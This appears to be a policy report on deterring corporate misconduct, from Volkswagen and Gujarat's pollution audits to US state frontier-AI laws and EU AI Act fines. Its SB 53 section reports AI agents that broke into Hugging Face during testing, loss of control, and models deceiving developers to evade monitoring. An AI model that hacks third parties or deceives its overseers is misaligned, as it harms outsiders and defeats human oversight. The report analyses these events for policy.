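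The size of the penalty may have encouraged Volkswagen to keep lying after it had sold the cars. In April 2014, employees warned a supervisor about the fines the company could face for each vehicle. Confessing would have made a penalty for the cars already sold certain, while concealment offered some chance of avoiding it. A large, reliable discount for companies that report themselves would weaken this incentive. Mozilla's leniency towards Comodo, a certificate authority that promptly reported a break-in, had a similar purpose.

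Similar allegations continued after the Volkswagen case. In 2024 the engine maker Cummins paid $1.675 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that it had fitted illegal software to hundreds of thousands of pickup engines, including some for 2019 models. Cummins had designed the earlier engines before Volkswagen was caught, so the settlement is only weak evidence that Volkswagen's penalty failed to deter others.

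### Auditors whom the factories paid

Regulators could have someone else collect the evidence. Gujarat tried this in 1996, when its pollution regulator had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 factories, according to *Fighting Pollution with Data* (Pande, 2016). The state's High Court ordered the factories with the most potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends the regulator a report.

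But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

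The system had strong safeguards on paper, but they helped little because the regulator did not trust the audit reports and gave them only a cursory review. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor and shut off the water and electricity of a factory that submitted no audit. No auditor could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers drew lots to put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Four things changed for the first group:

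- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

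The researchers also secretly repeated measurements at some factories audited under the old rules. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit, when 59% actually did. Auditors reported 73% of particulate readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. They apparently chose numbers low enough to comply but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

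The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the factories where its fee did not depend on the client, so better auditors do not explain the drop. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

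The experiment tested all four changes together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus mattered. But the researchers doubt that higher fees would have achieved much without checks, since an auditor could have kept the extra money or shared it with the factory.

### Which factories became cleaner

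More honest reports reduce pollution only if somebody acts on them. Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories. EPIC India, a research institute involved in the work, puts the fall at 28%. Water pollution fell clearly, but air pollution hardly changed.

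The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The high readings were probably real, because other measurements at the same factories were also very high.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator punished them more severely. In its records, severe actions, meaning a warning of closure or an order to cut off electricity, made up fewer than 10% of actions when a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% when emissions were above ten times the limit. Greenstone (2013) likewise observes that weaker penalties led to little reduction in pollution.

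Honest audits made detection more likely for every factory, but only the worst polluters faced a punishment large enough for this to raise their expected penalty much. A factory slightly over the limit could expect only a letter, so a higher chance of being caught did not justify buying new equipment. The experiment also cannot rule out that the dirtiest factories had the cheapest improvements left to make.

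The reform was inexpensive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that it cost $1,300 a factory, including some of what factories spent on pollution control, and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat officially adopted the new rules in January 2015. 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of this kind, attributes this partly to broad agreement beforehand, even among factories and auditors, that the old system was not working. The test lasted only two years, though, and the engineers who repeat the measurements might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

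The external auditors that leading American AI developers have agreed to hire, and those that Illinois requires by law, could face the same conflict of interest. An auditor of frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one for an honest report could cost it much of its income. Under an alternative modeled on the Gujarat rules, developers would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat some tests without notice. The second team could rerun an automated test fairly cheaply if it had the same access to the model. Frequent reassignment would be harder, because an auditor may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex industries for this reason.

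### Why more inspections changed little

Alongside the audits, the same economists worked with the regulator to test a more obvious remedy, doubling the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of factories (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Preliminary figures from 3ie (2019) show that visits rose from about two a year to four, with the regulator's recently retired staff doing much of the extra work. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but the factories complied only slightly more often.

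The researchers think the extra visits had disappointing results because they were assigned at random. Random visits are appealing because, as J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* explains, fixed rules stop inspectors from pursuing their own goals. But the paper adds that a regulator with few resources and incomplete information also needs some freedom to choose where to look. The Gujarat regulator used that freedom well. It visited half of the factories less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the only factories likely to face severe punishment. The experiment doubled the expected penalty for most factories, but that penalty had been very small to begin with.

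Duflo and colleagues used a mathematical model based on the experiment to estimate that visits to factories the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator still knew too little about how much each factory polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Even a regulator that could inspect every frontier AI company would have to decide which models and precautions to examine closely.

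### Likelihood, size and publicity

Inspections, fines and news of other companies' fines can each deter violations, and studies outside India help to separate their effects. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward's 2005 study of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills found that after a regulator fined one mill, the rate of violations in that state fell by about two thirds over the following year. Most of the drop came from mills that had not been fined. They responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, presumably because the fine convinced them that their regulator was serious. Warnings and other measures without a fine had no detectable effect.

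A fine on one company can therefore change how likely its neighbours think they are to be fined, even though the law and the number of inspectors stay the same. This effect requires publicity and probably a shared regulator. But the mills measured and reported most of this pollution themselves. Lying in such a report is a crime, and the researchers had reasons to trust the data, but given what happened in Gujarat, some mills may have reported larger reductions in pollution than they made.

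Publicity may also hurt a company through its customers and investors, though perhaps not by much when the victims are strangers. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost market value, but only by about as much as they paid in legal penalties. Investors apparently expected few customers to leave over pollution that harmed other people. Volkswagen had more to lose because it had also deceived its own buyers. An AI company whose carelessness harms outsiders may be more like an ordinary polluter than like Volkswagen.

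In 2014, Sally Simpson and co-authors reviewed the wider research on corporate crime for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They found that laws, punishments and inspections had small or inconsistent effects when used separately, while combinations of measures deterred crime more reliably. The review covered very different offences and methods, including surveys about what people would do in imagined situations, so its averages are weak evidence about any particular law. Still, the result is consistent with Gujarat, where honest audits worked best on factories that already faced severe punishment.

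On this evidence, raising the chance of detection works when a serious penalty follows, but more frequent inspections do little if they seldom lead to punishment. The separate effect of larger fines is harder to establish because severe penalties are rare, regulators reserve them for the worst cases, and a company may not expect one until another company has received one.

### What a company can pay

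Volkswagen could afford $20 billion, but many companies could not, and none could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". A company can lose at most what it owns, so it treats any larger harm as if it were equal to the value of its assets. It therefore takes too few precautions and may enter a dangerous business that it would avoid if it had to bear the whole loss.

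Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, the disaster would cause $10 trillion of harm, and the company is worth $500 billion. The precaution is worth up to $100 billion to society, which is 1% of the harm. If the company cares only about its own losses, it will spend no more than $5 billion, 1% of its value, even if the legal penalty is raised above $500 billion.

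As in the two-company example, the limit also applies to fines for skipping a precaution before any harm occurs. If a company gains $5 billion by skipping it, and the largest possible fine is everything the company owns, then for the fine to deter it, the chance of detection has to be above 1% if the company is worth $500 billion and above 50% if it is worth $10 billion. A fine is even less likely to deter a developer that is about to lose the race and expects to be worth very little if it does.

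Insurers could act as gatekeepers, but the law would have to make cover compulsory. Few companies would buy enough voluntarily, because they would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Insurers also have limited assets, so this works for large accidents but not for a loss of $10 trillion. Criminal penalties for managers do not depend on the company's wealth, but they require someone to discover the offence and a functioning court, which might not exist after the worst disasters.

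When the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay, Shavell's analysis therefore favours safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. A regulator can refuse to certify an untested product, as the American authorities threatened to do with Volkswagen's 2016 models. It can also fine a company for missing a required test. If the test would have cost $50 million and the regulator detects half of all violations, a fine of just over $100 million would offset the saving from skipping the test, though not the value of any lead gained. A large developer can pay a fine of that size.

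## State laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes large AI developers publish their own safety rules and follow them. The developers largely decide what those rules contain. None of the three states requires particular safety tests or approves models before release.

### What SB 53 prohibits

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it reduces the danger and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. It must also publish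 a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows the attorney general to sue a large developer for a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
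- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Releasing a dangerous model is not one of the listed violations. If a developer's framework allowed the release, and the developer published the required documents, told the truth and reported any incident on time, it would not have violated the law even if the model helped someone kill thousands of people.

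SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. A company with less revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a shorter report and disclose incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed bills containing outright bans. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence, which is $100 million or $300 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing.

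Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but objected that the bill applied only to the largest models, regardless of how risky their uses were. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The governor then negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the final version with the California and Illinois laws, lists no ban on release.

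There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A ban on "unreasonable" risk would also leave judges to decide what is unreasonable when experts still disagree about how to test for danger. But if the law requires no minimum level of precaution, a careless developer that promises little can comply as easily as a careful one.

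### How the three laws differ

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in the summer of 2026. It copies much of California's SB 53, including the definitions, and adds a yearly audit. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, but not universities doing academic research | The same thresholds as California |
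| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new model | Much the same as California | Much the same, and file a disclosure statement with the state |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
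| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. In Illinois, as in California, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

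Of these laws, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to requiring a licence. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file, but the state does not have to approve the model before release. KPMG lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a required statement, so a developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000.

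The audits may do more. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform, and can also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes.

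An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still receive an excellent report. The audit makes it harder for a developer to secretly break its commitments, but does not require it to make any particular commitment.

In July 2025 a California committee proposed that SB 53 also require yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law instead requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

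### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as a High cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

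OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning that it could work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report.

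The disagreement is about both what the framework means and how autonomous the model is. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. If he is right, OpenAI should have added the safeguards or changed its framework before the release. As for the model, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international tests of autonomous work. The safeguards might therefore have been necessary even on OpenAI's reading of the framework.

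SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The requirement that developers follow their own frameworks has no such exception, so an honest misreading of the framework could still be a violation, though a court might impose a smaller penalty.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 does not require the office to answer such a complaint, and the Midas Project cannot itself sue for the penalty. The uncertainty about whether there is an investigation probably weakens the law's effect on other developers, who can learn very little from an unconfirmed one. In the study of American paper mills, a fine on one mill improved behaviour at its neighbours, but they knew about the fine.

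The complaint shows that publishing a framework makes some violations much easier to detect. The Midas Project made its accusation within days of the release by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report, without inspectors or secret documents. Volkswagen's deception, by contrast, went undetected for years.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

California concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The break-in nonetheless looks like the kind of event that a law on frontier AI should cover.

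The definition of a critical safety incident makes this conclusion understandable. An incident has to fit one of four descriptions:

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | How it applies to the breach |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and this causes death or injury | No death or injury reported |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
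| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Control was lost, but no death or injury reported |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last description fits best. It excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but this exclusion may not apply because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Even after a successful break-in, someone would still have to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI and that their behaviour made a catastrophe on the scale of the second row materially more likely.

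The breach might have qualified under the July 2025 version of the bill, which covered loss of control that damaged property, and covered deception whether or not it showed a higher catastrophic risk. Later amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Wiener now considers the narrower law a mistake.

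A narrow definition of a reportable incident helps officials notice the important ones, which they might miss if developers reported every odd result from their huge numbers of tests. But requiring actual injury excludes near misses, which are often the best warning. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), concludes that California needs to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Illinois and New York would not obviously do better, since KPMG describes essentially the same kinds of incident in all three states, and a 72-hour deadline makes no difference for incidents that developers don't have to report.

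SB 53 could still apply even if the breach was not reportable. The law requires a developer's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI broke a commitment it had made on this subject, the attorney general could sue.

### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of nearly $70 billion a year, which OpenAI had not confirmed. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in under eight minutes and $3 million, the maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, in about 23 minutes. A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold would need about 17 and a half hours to earn $1 million, so the same maximum fine is a heavier punishment for a smaller company.

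How well a fine deters a violation depends on how it compares with the gain. In the invented example of a delayed release, waiting three weeks cost a company $300 million in sales, even when all its rivals waited too. If a company could save those three weeks by violating its framework, a $1 million fine would take away a third of 1% of the gain, even if the company were certain to be caught. The California Legislature cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but even $10 million would be only about 3% of the gain.

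The total could be larger because the maximum applies to each violation, and SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a court treated each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, a month could cost $30 million. That is still a tenth of the gain in this example, so most of the deterrence would have to come from other consequences.

Bad publicity could easily cost more than the fine. A 0.03% fall in the value of a $1 trillion company costs its shareholders $300 million. The attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, so the case would probably become public. Business customers might then worry that a developer that broke its safety rules would also be careless with their data. However, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that polluters lost little market value beyond their legal penalties. Customers may care even less about a missing test if nobody has been hurt.

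SB 53 also keeps private much of the information most likely to embarrass developers. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's yearly summaries of them must be anonymized. Developers confidentially submit summaries of their assessments of internal risks to the state. An incident may therefore not affect a developer's reputation unless the developer discloses it or someone else finds out.

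Employees are the most likely source of evidence about what happens inside a company. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a violation or a substantial danger. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

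These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who works on another part of the model and notices a false safety claim may not qualify. The Legislature removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments weakened safeguards critics had sought. "Illusion" is perhaps too strong, because SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations.

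An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could cost a developer far more than a fine if it delayed a release. But SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The attorney general might try to use California's general law against unfair business practices to stop a release that breached a framework, but that would be much less certain to work than the explicit power in SB 1047.

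Lawsuits by victims are another possible cost. SB 53 leaves existing liability law in place, and a developer's framework lists the precautions it thought necessary. If the developer skipped one of them and someone died, the victim's lawyer could use the broken promise as evidence of negligence. Such lawsuits might eventually matter more than the state's penalties, but they come only after someone has been harmed, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

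### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

SB 53 lets a developer that finds its framework too demanding change it rather than break it and pay the fine. The developer must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose a company has promised in its framework to run a test that costs $20 million. Breaking the promise would cost it $1 million in fines and $30 million from bad publicity. Removing the promise from the framework in advance would cost it $5 million from criticism.

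| Choice | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Run the test | $20 million |
| Break the promise | $31 million |
| Remove the promise first | $5 million |

The company removes the promise, then skips the test without paying a fine. Raising the fine to $100 million would not change this. The company would run the test only if the law required it directly, or if the embarrassment of removing the promise outweighed the expense of keeping it.

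SB 53 also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a promise to take "appropriate" measures is harder to break than an easily checked promise to run a named test before every release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The 30-day rule also lets a developer change its framework shortly before a release and publish the change afterwards, when the model might already have spent much of its time as the leading model.

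Some evidence is consistent with this incentive, but it doesn't establish that the law caused developers to weaken their promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as the reason. In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI had already given itself permission to lower its safeguards in response to a rival, so developers were evidently willing to weaken their promises for other reasons too.

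There are also limits on how much a developer can cut from its framework. The framework must address all ten subjects and describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and accepted best practices. This requires only a description, but as standards become more specific, a developer that ignores them would have to say so publicly, and customers or rivals could compare its framework with others.

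Published frameworks may also help developers trust each other. A developer has more reason to expect a rival to take precautions if it can read the rival's promises and the law punishes lies about them. But trust is not enough when a developer would gain a lot by defecting, and SB 53's fines are far too small to remove a large gain. The trust it creates is therefore most useful where publicity, customers or cheap precautions have already removed that gain.

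### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That conduct closely matches what OpenAI's own agents had done. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

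Critics suspected another motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, who thought such rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies. New developers would need extra staff, technology, policies and committees, all of which cost money and take time. A year earlier, OpenAI had made much the same argument against regulation in a letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

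A rule can protect large developers from smaller competitors if its cost does not scale with company size. If a committee and its paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and less than 0.01% for one earning $70 billion. Computing costs are more proportional, because a smaller developer with less activity would have less to monitor, but the cost of building or buying the monitoring system would still be partly fixed.

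SB 53 already exempts most small companies from its heaviest duties. In July 2025 a legislative committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A small start-up would also be exempt from OpenAI's proposals if they used the same threshold. The objection is more serious for companies about to cross the threshold, or for smaller ones if the state later lowers it. KPMG expects the number of companies covered could grow quickly by 2030.

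The proposal could still be good even though it serves OpenAI's interests. OpenAI said that securing its systems had been expensive, and a company already paying for a precaution wants its rivals to pay too. A common rule would also reduce its exposure to careless rivals, which is the purpose of a safety standard. Kimura accepted that the rules might both protect OpenAI from competition and be necessary. Legislators could reduce that protection by sharing monitoring tools with smaller developers or by basing the rules on a model's abilities rather than its developer's size.

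### The White House accord and federal override

California's legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's post. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that legislators had passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy, including some on auditing. One of these, SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September, requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots. Such audits may help an auditing industry develop, but auditing child safety is a different task from checking whether a frontier model can help someone make a weapon.

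The White House chose self-regulation instead. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would face no fine, so the accord's effect on the payoff from defecting depends almost entirely on publicity and on what the auditors reveal.

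State law might give the accord some legal force. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a developer publicly claimed to follow the accord's controls on such risks while ignoring them, the attorney general could argue that it had violated SB 53. The attorney general could argue the same if a developer copied those controls into its framework and then failed to follow them. Both commitments are voluntary, but making either would create a legal duty in California.

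The federal government has also tried to weaken the state laws. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against what it called "onerous and excessive" state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a national law that would override state rules. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) notes that two earlier attempts in Congress had failed and that the administration named the RAISE Act among the laws it objected to. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would need Congress to act or a court to rule in its favour. In August, KPMG considered it unclear whether anyone would challenge the three frontier laws.

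SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California can also accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal requirements are at least as strict. Illinois has a broader version of this arrangement, but only for federal rules that also require independent audits.

Even the threat of an override weakens the incentive to comply. A developer deciding in 2026 whether to hire staff for the Illinois audits of 2028 has to guess whether the law will still be in force by then. If it thinks the law has a one-half chance of surviving, it will count the already small penalties at half their size.

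For now the state laws have effects well beyond the three states, because developers offer the same models across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore describes them as a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well, despite the federal government's opposition. Wiener has proposed SB 53 as the model for a national law. If Congress passed such a law, the same duties would apply nationwide. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers' frameworks would become voluntary again, and the accord would lose any legal force that California's law had given it.

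## The EU AI Act: fines and loss of market access

California can fine a developer at most $1 million for violating its frontier AI law, however much the developer earns. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine grows with a company's revenue, and regulators can also order a dangerous model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained both powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and had used neither by early December.

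### Duties and outright bans

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. Article 53 requires these companies to document their models for regulators and for businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data.

Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which may pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws. The developer of such a model must:

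- evaluate it, which includes trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the data centres it runs in.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness notes.

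Article 5 bans some practices outright, such as AI that harmfully manipulates people, exploits their vulnerabilities or scores them unfairly. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Violating these bans carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But none of the bans covers releasing a powerful model without testing it. That would violate Article 55, for which the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

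### From a letter to a recall

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Its powers range from asking questions to removing a model.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and explanations | Since August |
| Evaluation | Get access to a model and test it | None announced |
| Corrective order | Require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk | None announced |
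| Market restriction | Limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it | None announced |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | None |

The Commission can fine a company without waiting for other measures to fail. It can do so if the company violates Article 53 or 55, ignores an information request, refuses access to a model or disobeys an order. In each case, the company must have acted intentionally or negligently.

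Legal commentaries give different maximum fines for withholding information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives 1% of turnover, while a law firm's commentary on Mondaq gives 3%. The correct figure is 3%, because Article 101 of the Act sets that as the single maximum for all these offences. If the maximum for withholding information were lower, a company with a serious violation to hide would have a good reason to refuse to answer.

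According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure facilities for testing the most advanced models. If these work, the Commission can check developers' claims itself and will rely less on the evidence they supply. Volkswagen exploited regulators' reliance on such evidence.

### Eleven days of revenue

The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $70 billion, that is $2.1 billion, or 2,100 times California's maximum for one violation. The €15 million alternative is the higher maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. It can be a much larger share of their turnover, such as 30% for a company with a turnover of €50 million.

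The percentage applies to turnover in the previous financial year, so the fine is lighter for a company that is growing quickly. If revenue has tripled since then, a maximum of 3% amounts to only 1% of current revenue, or less than four days' worth.

Whether a fine of 11 days' revenue is enough to deter a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rules. The company in the earlier example of a delayed release earned $1 billion a week, or $52 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be $1.56 billion. The next table shows how much it saves by skipping a delay and how likely the maximum fine would have to be to cancel that saving.

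| Rivals that keep working | Saving from skipping three weeks | Chance of a fine needed | Saving from skipping six weeks | Chance of a fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.3 billion | 19% | $0.6 billion | 38% |
| 1 | $0.7 billion | 43% | $1.3 billion | 83% |
| 4 | $1.5 billion | 96% | $2.4 billion | No chance is high enough |

The fine could therefore deter a company whose rivals are also waiting, but it would have little effect in a close race, where the temptation to skip precautions is greatest.

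Actual fines may also be far below the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. Lawfare calculates that 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion, which puts its turnover above €300 billion. The fine was therefore less than 0.3% of turnover, or about one day of revenue. At that rate, the company in the example would pay about $156 million, less than it saves by skipping even the cheapest delay in the table.

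### What losing the EU market would cost

Removal from the market can cost more than a fine because the loss continues until the company complies. Suppose the company in the example makes a fifth of its revenue in the EU, or $0.2 billion a week. If it could sell nothing there, eight weeks of lost revenue would be as much as the maximum fine.

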